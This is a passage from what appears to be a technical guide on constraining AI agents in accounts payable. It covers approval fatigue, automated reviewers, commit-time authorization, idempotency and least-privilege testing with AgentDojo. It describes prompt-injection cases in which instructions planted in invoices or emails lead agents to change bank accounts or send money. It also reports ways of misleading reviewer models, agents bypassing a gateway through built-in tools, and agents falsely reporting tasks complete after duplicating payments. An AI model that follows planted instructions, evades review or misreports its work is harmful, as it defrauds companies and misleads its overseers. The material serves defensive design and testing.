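| Hosts prompt unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having hosts relay questions helps little because so few servers send any. Prompting for every tool not marked safe closes most of the gap, and the remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools that their servers mark as safe. However, harmless flagged tools would then trigger prompts in 82.6% of pairs instead of 32.5%. The full number of unnecessary prompts is probably higher, because that column mostly leaves out unlabelled lookups, which would also trigger them.

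A company can avoid many of these prompts if it has classified its own tools. The accounts-payable agent's three lookups never need a prompt, however they are annotated, and the tier rules determine which other calls do. Prompting for every call is a sensible temporary default for a newly connected server that nobody has reviewed.

### How often people approve without checking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are probably harmless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

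The test environment was not the testers' own, so they had less to lose than a clerk handling real money, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative. But people do better when they expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed a third of the threats, and 7% approved everything, even though about 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew they were being tested. False invoices are much rarer, so an approver in accounts payable has less reason to stay alert.

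In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers consider habit the more likely explanation.

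### Asking less often

The most direct remedy is to send fewer requests. A tier rule does this for small payments that match their records. The broker should also limit how many requests an agent can make, because a deceived agent can keep asking until someone gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found no per-run limit in any of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure it. Their own design has limits, but these don't entirely solve the problem, since flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated approver.

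Hartman adds mandatory pauses after a run of approvals and tests the approver's attention with occasional harmless requests made to look suspicious. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long streak of approvals.

With batching, the finance team could review one list of forty draft payments, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, instead of answering forty prompts during the day. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with a larger decision. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the comparison doesn't show that batching would catch more fraud. An "approve all" button would again let people approve without checking, this time for forty payments at once. The company could require a separate decision for each unusual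 payment and let the approver accept the rest together.

Limits set in advance work only if they decide whether an action is allowed, instead of leaving the decision to a later prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

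Rules that allow actions without asking a person each time are often too broad. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have permitted all commands from a program such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A finance department can do better than these users because it can specify the exact amounts and suppliers allowed once for everyone and have the broker enforce them.

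### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second language model that permits or blocks the agent's proposed actions. In Anthropic's study, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With this reviewer, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In tests with artificial cases, it blocked 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks.

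Neither company treats its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic's reviewer still missed 7% of attacks after improvements. A rule that compares a payment's account number with the one on file catches every mismatch, so a reviewer that misses one false payment in ten is a weak substitute.

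Reviewers do better when they know exactly what the task permits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) supports this with tests of the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks with a defined set of permitted targets. For accounts payable, the host could give the reviewer the invoice, supplier and maximum amount that the clerk selected. Hiding the results of the agent's calls from the reviewer, as Claude Code and Qwen Code do, has a tradeoff. The reviewer still sees the user's messages and the calls themselves. In accounts payable, this would keep the supplier's text away from the reviewer, but it would also prevent the reviewer from noticing that the invoice looks wrong.

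Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, though its own figures suggest that an ordinary prompt after the automated check would add little. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 of 1,053. A finance manager who receives two or three requests a week, each with the relevant facts, may do better than a tester halfway through a long session. The manager can also get information that isn't in the request, for example by phoning supplier 118 to ask whether it has changed banks.

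## Carrying out an approved write

At 14:04 someone in finance approves the release of draft 5520, which pays €1,840 to supplier 118 for invoice 4471. The approval card shows an account ending in 3021. At 14:05 the agent gets a payment token that is valid for two minutes. At 14:06 a colleague is deceived by an email that seems to come from the supplier and replaces the account on file with one ending in 7754. A few seconds later the agent releases the draft, and the finance system sends the money to the new account.

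The token and the approval are both genuine, and the token has not expired and contains the right invoice, supplier and amount. But both describe the payment as it stood a minute or two earlier, while the finance system looks up the account number only when it pays. Adding the account number to the token helps only if the finance system compares it with the account it is about to pay, in the same step as the payment. If a broker makes the comparison and then forwards the request, the account can still change before the finance system pays.

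Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that one could occur in 56 of 66 benchmark tasks for agents. Defences on the agent's side have so far reduced these flaws only slightly. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools lowered their rate in completed runs from 12% to 8%.

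Finance software may offer a partial defence. In SAP's accounting software, a company can mark fields in a supplier's record as sensitive. A change to such a field takes effect at once, but the software leaves the supplier out of payment runs until a second person confirms the change. In SAP's current cloud product, this block covers the automatic payment run but not manual payments, according to *Dual Control Sensitive Fields for Supplier/Customer Master*. If `release_payment` posts a manual payment, the block would not have stopped the €1,840 from being paid.

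### What must be true at commit

A write becomes lasting when it is committed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a rule for that moment, called commit-time authorization. Under this rule, a service may make a change only if it has at least one complete justification for exactly that change, and every part of the justification still holds. The approval must be live and match the exact action, and the facts it rests on must be current. Any step that had to come first must have finished, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that the action belongs to.

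The formal version starts with the exact effect *c*, which consists of an identifier, a target, an operation and a fingerprint of the contents. The current state of all the relevant records is σ, and the two together are *x* = (σ, *c*). A candidate justification *J* has five parts:

| Part of *J* | Meaning | For draft 5520 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant *g* | Someone with authority permits the effect | The approval from finance |
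| Premises *P* | Facts on which the approval depends | Supplier 118's account ends in 3021 |
| Dependencies *O* | Steps that must finish first | The warehouse has recorded the delivery |
| Binding *b* | The request is the effect that the grant covers | Draft 5520, invoice 4471, €1,840 |
| Eligibility *e* | The route is still open | The clerk has not cancelled the task |

A policy Π lists the parts that a given kind of write needs and who may vouch for each. The condition is then:

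```text
Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
              ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O)
              ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

CTA(x, C)   = there is some J in C for which Valid(x, J)
```

*C* is the set of justifications available for the write. `Shape` requires every part on the policy's list to appear exactly once, `Trusted` requires each part to come from a source the policy accepts, and `Coherent` requires all parts to refer to the same justification. The remaining tests use the state at commit, not the state the agent saw earlier.

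The payment at 14:06 fails `Current` because the account on file no longer ends in 3021. If the approver had withdrawn the approval, the payment would fail `Live`, and if the agent had submitted draft 5521 instead, it would fail `Bound`. A payment needs only one valid justification, so if two managers have approved it separately, it can still go ahead after one withdraws.

### Why one justification must supply every part

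A simpler check would look for a live approval, then for current facts, and accept the write if it found both. Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show how this check can fail. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, and approval 4's statement that the ticket is at version 8 is still true. The simpler check combines the two and accepts a write to the ticket, although no live approval covers version 8.

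The same could happen with supplier 118. One manager approves a payment to the account ending in 3021. After the supplier's bank details change, another manager approves a payment to the account ending in 7754, then phones the supplier and withdraws the approval. The first approval is still valid, and the account ending in 7754 is still the current one. A check that combined the first approval with the second account number would allow a payment to the thief.

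`Coherent` prevents this by requiring every claim to carry the identifier of the justification it was issued for. A single justification must satisfy every condition, which is stricter than allowing different justifications to satisfy different conditions. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, if issuers are honest, identifiers are unique and the policy requires a premise, any accepted justification contains a live approval given for the current version. This kind of pooling appeared only in cases constructed for the paper's tests, so it is less pressing than a stale or mismatched approval.

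### Stale and mismatched approvals in real products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product carried out something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for example, showed users a command without its arguments, and OpenClaw turned permission for one exact command into permission to run the same program with any arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still relied on it. In one case, OpenClaw ran an approved script after its contents had been rewritten. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen in deployed software but not how common they are.

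Two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the records it was based on. In one test with LangChain, a record changed while a call was waiting for approval. All 28 affected writes went through without valid authority, while a check at commit refused all 28 in matching runs.

In a coding test, OpenHands agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed a bug and tried to publish the fix to production. In some runs, the release service silently revoked the approval for the write after the agent had read it. A service that checked only the state of the code repository applied all twelve writes whose approval had been revoked, and the published code passed its tests. A service that also checked the approval at commit applied none of them, but still applied all twelve writes whose approval was intact. These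 totals follow from the design, since only the second service checked for a valid approval. The agents' responses to a refusal are more informative. In 11 of the 12 cases they published to a staging system for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed, and in the other case the agent stopped.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but not enough to replace the check. In another study, each model did 36 tasks during which an approval or a relevant fact changed. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of them through an unauthorized write, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, these numbers fell to one and zero. When the models could look up the current status but had to decide to do so themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol's number fell to two and Sonnet's only to 22. Even when an agent looks up the status, it can change before the agent writes.

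The check is fast. When admitting requests one at a time, Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, had a median time 0.17–0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler authorizer using the same evidence. The complete path took 47–57 milliseconds.

### Putting the check in the finance system

If the finance system also stores the approvals, one database transaction can do all the work:

```text
begin transaction
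  lock draft 5520, its approval and supplier 118's record
  refuse unless the approval is live, unused and names draft 5520
  refuse unless the draft still pays €1,840 for invoice 4471
  refuse unless supplier 118's account is still the approved one
  mark the approval as used
  write a payment order containing the approved account number
commit
```

The locks stop anyone from changing the account between the comparison and the payment order. The order has to contain the account number itself, because if a job at five o'clock looked up the supplier's account again before contacting the bank, the account could have changed since the comparison. Marking the approval as used is an addition to commit-time authorization, which does not by itself limit how many times an approval can be used.

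A separate service often holds the approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's design, that service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact write, and the finance system uses it up in the same transaction as the payment. Revocation can therefore take effect slightly late. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, a payment can still go through up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued, even if the approval has since been revoked. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 10.002 seconds.

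Like a broker, this check works only if every protected write passes through it, including payments from a spreadsheet import. The policy must also list every fact that matters. A policy that left out the bank account would have approved the theft at 14:06, because every other condition was met. The services that confirm approvals and facts must also be trustworthy. The Lean proofs cover a model of the design, not the prototype's code.

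Listing too much can also block writes unnecessarily. If the approval depends on the whole supplier record, correcting a phone number will block the payment. When sixteen test requests relied on the same version of one record, the first to finish changed the version and the service refused the other fifteen. For payments, the account number is a better premise than the record's version number.

A company that rents its finance system may be unable to change what happens at commit. It can have the broker recheck everything just before forwarding the call, but in Santos-Grueiro's tests such rechecks caught only approvals that had already been withdrawn and missed those withdrawn a moment after the recheck. If the system allows it, the company could also stop staff from editing a supplier's bank details while a payment to that supplier awaits release.

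### Eight ways a workflow can fail

The check at commit decides whether a write may happen, but the agent may still not learn whether it did. Trofimov and Novikov, whose census of tool annotations appeared earlier, also catalogue eight failures that can occur even when each tool works as designed:

| Failure | Example in accounts payable | What the API needs to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent repeats a payment that had already gone through | A way to recognise a repeated request |
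| Missing effect | The agent assumes a payment succeeded and closes the invoice | A reliable answer about the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent reverses a payment that never happened | The same, before any reversal |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a task, but its payment stands | Staging, or a reversal that works |
| Premature effect | The agent announces a payment that the approver then rejects | A dry run or a hold |
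| Contaminated work | One agent emails a payment date based on a draft that another deletes | A record of what depends on what |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents update a supplier from the same old version | Versions, locks or a fixed order |
| Phantom compensation | The supplier acts on a notice that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees the notice, and when |

The first three begin with a call whose outcome is unknown. The agent can repeat the call, carry on as if it had worked, or try to undo it, and each choice is wrong in some cases.

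### The invoice paid twice

Suppose the finance system pays invoice 4471 but its reply is lost. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, so supplier 118 is paid twice and receives €3,680.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique value that the caller attaches to a write and reuses whenever it repeats that write. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, an IETF draft last revised in October, describe how a server should respond:

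| Request | Server's response |
|---|---|
| New key | Carries out the write |
| Known key, same contents, first request finished | Returns a result consistent with the first |
| Known key, first request still running | Returns 409, "conflict" |
| Known key, different contents | Returns 422, an error |

Several payment companies already work in much this way. MCP's `idempotentHint` is no substitute, because it does not supply a key.

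Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much keys matter, using nine models and 25,930 runs on simulated services. When only the reply was lost, leading models that had been told to act exactly once checked whether the write had taken effect before retrying, and duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When they checked while the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, because no error appeared to prompt the agent to check. In a comparison of four models, offering a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

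Li proves that checking whether a write went through before retrying cannot solve the problem of a slow request. When a payment request times out, it may never have arrived, or the finance system may carry it out ten minutes later. Until then, the agent sees no payment in either case. If the request never arrived, the agent has to retry to finish the job, but if the request is only delayed, retrying within those ten minutes pays twice. Waiting works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When Li's simulated delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for up to an hour produced exactly one write in 84% of runs and took an average of 50 minutes per run. Using keys, with code that attached them automatically, produced exactly one write in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

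The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or created a new one for the retry. None of the 432 late retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The company's own code should therefore create the key. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* advises against deriving it from anything the model writes, because a retry may be worded differently. It suggests combining the identifiers of the agent's run, the step and the tool. But if the clerk restarts the task, the run has a new identifier and the payment gets a new key. It is safer to generate a random key when the approver approves draft 5520 and store it with the draft.

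Keys also expire. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says Stripe may delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key starts a new request. If a payment times out on Friday but still goes through, retrying it on Monday could send it again. The finance system should therefore also refuse to release any draft a second time, with or without a key.

If approvals are single-use, the transaction should look up the key before checking the approval, and return the stored result if it finds one. If the finance system checked the approval first, a retry would fail because the original request had already used the approval, and the agent would report that the payment had failed.

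Companies should also turn off automatic retries in client libraries for writes that have no key. In Li's test, these retries reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The clerk is unlikely to notice the mistake from the agent's report, since agents declared the task complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

### The reversal of a payment that never happened

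Suppose the release times out and the clerk learns that the goods never arrived. The agent tries to recover the money by recording a credit of €1,840 against supplier 118's next invoice. If the payment never went through, the supplier loses €1,840 that it was owed for something else.

A status query helps here. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, wrap each tool in code that checks whether the intended result exists, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers. The wrapper repeats a write only after a "no". For a reversal, the agent would record the credit only after a "yes". The query must check the record's details as well as its existence, because a recorded payment for invoice 4471 may have gone to a different account from the one approved.

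"No" has to mean that the payment will not happen, not just that it hasn't happened yet. Otherwise the agent skips the credit, and the delayed payment goes out a minute later. A good cancel operation would mark the original key as cancelled, so that the finance system refuses the original payment request if it arrives afterwards. Alternatively, the reversal can look up the original payment and do nothing if there isn't one. Trofimov and Novikov accept this version because the agent no longer has to guess.

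### Consequences that survive a cancellation

Suppose instead that the payment works, and the agent emails supplier 118 to say that the money is on its way. The supplier ships the next order. The company then discovers that the invoice was false and gets the payment back, but it cannot reverse the supplier's decision to ship, and the goods are already on a lorry.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing a change exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The email fails the third requirement as soon as it arrives. A change of bank details might meet all three, but only until the next payment goes out.

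Compensation is a further action, such as a refund or a correcting entry, that makes up for the first without exactly restoring the earlier state. Some effects of the first action often remain. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Some actions can't be compensated for at all, and software can mistake them for harmless ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that runs compensating actions automatically but assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it, so it would treat `email_supplier` as harmless.

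Undoing a write can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. If the agent restored supplier 118's old account number, it could overwrite new details that a clerk had just confirmed by phone. An undo is also a write, so it needs the same check at commit. In this case, the premise to check is that the account on file is still the one the agent entered.

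### Dry runs and staged drafts

It is usually better to find the problem before the write takes effect. A dry run reports what a write would do without doing it. For draft 5520, it could return the amount, the account and any rule that would block the payment. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the €1,600 total exceeds the budget and the flight is non-refundable. Asking for both prices first would have avoided this. Conditions can change after a dry run, so the real call should include the expected account and amount and fail if either has changed. The dry run should also be a separate tool, so that a read credential can authorize it.

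Staging a write as a draft goes further, because the agent can delete the draft if the task fails. Holding the email in an outbox until the bank confirmed the payment would have kept the supplier from shipping too early.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) applies this to whole workflows. The software holds back effects that it can delay, compensates reversible ones if the workflow fails, and holds irreversible ones until no earlier conflicting work can arrive. These steps determine when a write is ready, but they don't check whether it is still authorized. When Santos-Grueiro ran Atomix with a check on the resource alone, it released ten publications, six of them unauthorized. With a check on the approval as well, it released only the four that were authorized.

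Staging can't guarantee that irreversible actions in separate systems happen together. The agent might pay the supplier and then crash before sending the email. Unless both systems can prepare an action and wait for a shared signal to carry it out, the best the company can do is choose the order. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* passes on the advice to leave the action that is hardest to reverse until last, and to record how to undo each step before taking it.

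### When the internal API offers none of these

An old finance system may have no keys, status query, dry run or drafts. The company can put its own service in front and make that the only route to payments:

1. Before calling the finance system, the service saves the approved payment in its own database under a unique identifier and marks it as "sending". The database refuses a second entry for the same invoice.
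2. A single worker process sends the request. The model takes no part in retries.
3. The worker puts the identifier in a field that the finance system stores, such as the payment reference.
4. If the reply is unclear, the worker marks the payment as "unknown" and searches for the reference several times, since a recent payment may not appear at once.
5. If it finds the payment, it compares the amount and account with the approved ones. If it finds nothing, a clerk checks with the bank before anyone sends the payment again.

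The order of the first two steps determines which mistake is possible. *Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* gives sample code that records a write only after carrying it out, and acknowledges that a crash between the two steps causes a duplicate on restart. Two workers could also both find no record and make the same payment. Saving the record first prevents these duplicates, but a crash may then leave a payment unsent until a clerk investigates.

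Trofimov and Novikov argue that, unless the tool can establish whether a write took effect, the agent must risk a duplicate, risk a missing effect or leave the task unresolved. For payments, leaving the task unresolved is usually cheapest, because a late payment costs less than chasing a supplier for a refund. An alert that wakes an engineer during an outage is better sent twice than not at all.

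Li's results suggest that agents can handle this limit if the tool makes it obvious. Leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of writes that had no protection against repeats but could be looked up afterwards, because a search that found nothing gave them false confidence. They duplicated only 13% of writes that they could not look up at all, and asked a person 87% of the time in those cases. The service should therefore return "unknown, do not retry" instead of an ordinary timeout or an empty search result.

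## Testing whether the limits hold

Normal work won't reveal that a finance API has stopped checking tokens, because the API pays invoices either way. It also won't reveal that somebody switched off a broker rule during an outage and forgot to turn it back on. To find these faults, the company has to attempt the forbidden calls itself. OpenAI recommends testing plausible bypasses as well as the intended path, and keeping evidence of what the agent attempted and what happened.

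### A test plan for the invoice agent

These tests run on a copy of the finance system, with a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. The document server in the second test trusts the same token service as the finance server.

| Attempt | Expected refusal | Component that should refuse | Matching call that should succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a draft with the read token | 403, missing permission | MCP server | Release the same draft with its payment token |
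| Send the finance read token to the document server | 401 | Document server | Make the same request with a token for that server |
| Use a payment token three minutes after its issue | 401 | MCP server | Use an identical token within its two minutes |
| Call the payment address from the agent's host | No connection | Network | Release the same draft through the broker |
| Call it with an old finance key from a machine the network allows through | 403 | Finance API | Have the broker send the same request |
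| Plant the sentence about a new bank account in an invoice | 403 for `update_bank_details`, and the account stays the same | MCP server; the broker, when the server's check is off | Pay the same invoice without the sentence |
| Disable the clerk's account after the lookups, then request a payment token | Exchange refused | Token service | Make the same request for an active clerk with the same role |

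The test has to specify which component should refuse the call, because one control can hide the failure of another. If the network blocks the direct call to the finance API, the test doesn't show whether the API itself would have refused it, so the plan includes repeating the call from a machine that can reach the API.

Each attempt also needs a matching call that should succeed and differs in only one respect. A refused payment proves little if the server was down or the draft number was wrong, because every payment would then have failed. In the Corvic test, for example, one of the two connectors kept its key secret but never worked. The second test in the plan needs particular care because the document server would also refuse the finance token if it did not trust the company's token service at all, and that refusal would not show whether the audience check works.

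The planted instruction can also produce a false pass, because the model may ignore it and never attempt the harmful call. The company should therefore run this test twice, once with the real model and once with a script that always makes the call. The first run shows how the whole system behaves, and the second shows whether the permission blocks the call.

A test should check what changed or was sent, because an error message alone doesn't show that the limit held. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) put a unique fake secret into each run and searched for it in the data that reached the receiving service, rather than relying on the controls' own logs. Their detector still missed three leaks that later decoding revealed. For accounts payable, the tester can compare the ledger and supplier records before and after each attempt.

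The direct-call test should use every tool the agent has, including those built into its runtime, which are easy to leave out of the test plan. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested an external gateway with two agent runtimes whose own shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

### AgentDojo and its successors

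Much of the evidence on restricting agents comes from a method that *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced. This benchmark gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat system, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. Code then checks the simulation's final state to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. The original version had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user tasks to check that they are achievable, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. This check serves the same purpose as a matching permitted call.

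*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark to test rules on individual tool calls. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against these rules. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, and a logic solver works out whether each proposal narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Narrower rules take effect at once, while wider ones need approval. In the main experiments, Progent approved all the wider rules automatically to simulate a careless user.

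In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) instead turned a written company policy into fixed rules before the agent started. Under the three rules from their banking policy, the agent could pay only recipients the user had named or paid before, take new passwords only from the account holder, and change nothing the user did not ask to change. They also reran Progent with the same model and banking tasks.

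Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, let each agent call only the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution used for the agent's task, without restricting their arguments. The experiment used seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically proved security properties, but in a configuration that the proofs do not cover.

In this table, each pair of figures gives the result without and then with the restriction:

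| Experiment | Agent model | AgentDojo tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | All four settings | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| Progent, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | Banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% | 64.9% → 52.1% |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | 64.9% → 67.4% |
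| seL4 | GPT-4o mini | Banking and chat | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% | 46% → 43% |

With GPT-4o on ASB, a second benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% and left task completion about the same. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposal to widen them, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

The restrictions clearly reduced successful attacks, but their effect on normal work is less certain. In all four experiments, when there was no attack, the agent completed fewer tasks with the restrictions than without them. For NOMOS and seL4, the samples were too small to rule out chance. Under attack, a restriction can help the agent finish the user's task, because the agent may return to that task after a call is refused.

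Progent did worse in the rerun partly because of how users phrase requests. Twelve of its 16 remaining failures came from two tasks, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request named an account, so rules written from the request could not specify the right one. "Pay invoice 4471" also omits the account, but the company can take the number from the supplier's record. However, rules based on known recipients also block some legitimate payments. NOMOS blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill, and Kodathala's gateway blocked a legitimate first payment. The permitted calls in a test plan should therefore include a payment to a new supplier whom a manager has approved.

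None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026, and newer models follow far fewer planted instructions, as Anthropic's tests of its own models showed. The same pattern appeared in Progent's 2025 tests, where only 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it. The figures in the table are therefore poor predictors of how a new system will perform, but they show how much protection a restriction adds when the model follows a planted instruction.

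To separate attacks the rules stopped from attacks the model never attempted, Yu and colleagues counted attempts as well as successes. With NOMOS in place, the agent made a call containing the attacker's account number, or the new password the attacker wanted set, in 122 of 288 cases. The rules blocked the call in all 122. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases without restrictions and in 67 (27%) with them. That is well above the 7% measured with the real model, which often failed to do what the attacker wanted.

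*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed AgentDojo's recorded calls through a gateway without running a model. The gateway accepted only destinations the user had named or the organisation's directory listed, and it required a matching request for high-risk actions. It blocked 88.9% of the attacker's goals that involved a side effect, while allowing every call needed for 91 of 97 user tasks. A replay is easy to repeat after every policy change, but it cannot show how an agent reacts to a refusal.

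Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should go beyond attack success and measure things such as false refusals, the burden on users, delay and whether the audit trail survives. Even large experiments may provide little evidence about false refusals. In the tests by Millstone and colleagues, for example, only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through the enforcement layer unchanged.

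### Attacks that use a permitted tool

Every attack that still succeeded in Alhindi's experiments used only functions that the user's own task needed. With the real model, about half of these attacks used `send_money`. The agent had been given that function to pay a bill, and its permission did not restrict the recipient.

Checking the recipient leaves a smaller gap. NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of the 288 cases the agent followed the planted instruction and paid someone the user had paid before. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases, and the payments totaled $41,250. For accounts payable, the equivalent is a false invoice from supplier 118 itself. The company should add such an invoice to the test plan, with a delivery record that does not match it. The broker should refuse the payment.

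The contents of a permitted message can be harmful too. In Singh and Srinivasa's example, an agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and a planted instruction causes it to include a secret. A sandbox with no network access stopped the leak but also blocked the legitimate uploads. When a separate program sent approved requests on the agent's behalf, both the reports and the secrets got through. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file stopped most attacks, but two got past it by sending the value without its label. An agent allowed to email supplier 118 could leak a competitor's prices in the same way, even if the broker checks the address.

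Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's call directly into AgentDojo runs. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded despite the restrictions, four of them because the policy had not listed a dangerous combination of tools.

Alhindi's other experiment is the closest to the invoice agent. A team of five agents handled a firm's supplier payments, and only one of them could read email. An email with a genuine invoice contained a claim that the supplier had a new bank account and an instruction for any AI assistant to update the bank's records. Each agent on its own satisfied Meta's Rule of Two, but they passed text to one another. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those it changed the supplier's account. No money was lost, because the team had already approved the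 invoices with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser that returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached an agent and no account changed. The parser works for invoices because the agents need only a few fixed fields, but this approach would not work for an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

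### What agent frameworks leave to the developer

A developer who builds on a popular framework may assume that it already enforces some of these limits. *Delegation Without Trust*, by Dantuluri and Sundi, tested that assumption in August 2026. Their standard is that an agent must stay within its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything its model writes. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements. The last column shows how far MCP's July authorization specification meets each one by default:

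| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Every action traces back to a person's grant | Partly, but not across a chain of agents |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | No |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation quickly reaches the components that enforce it | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No |
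| Code outside the model makes the decisions | Partly |

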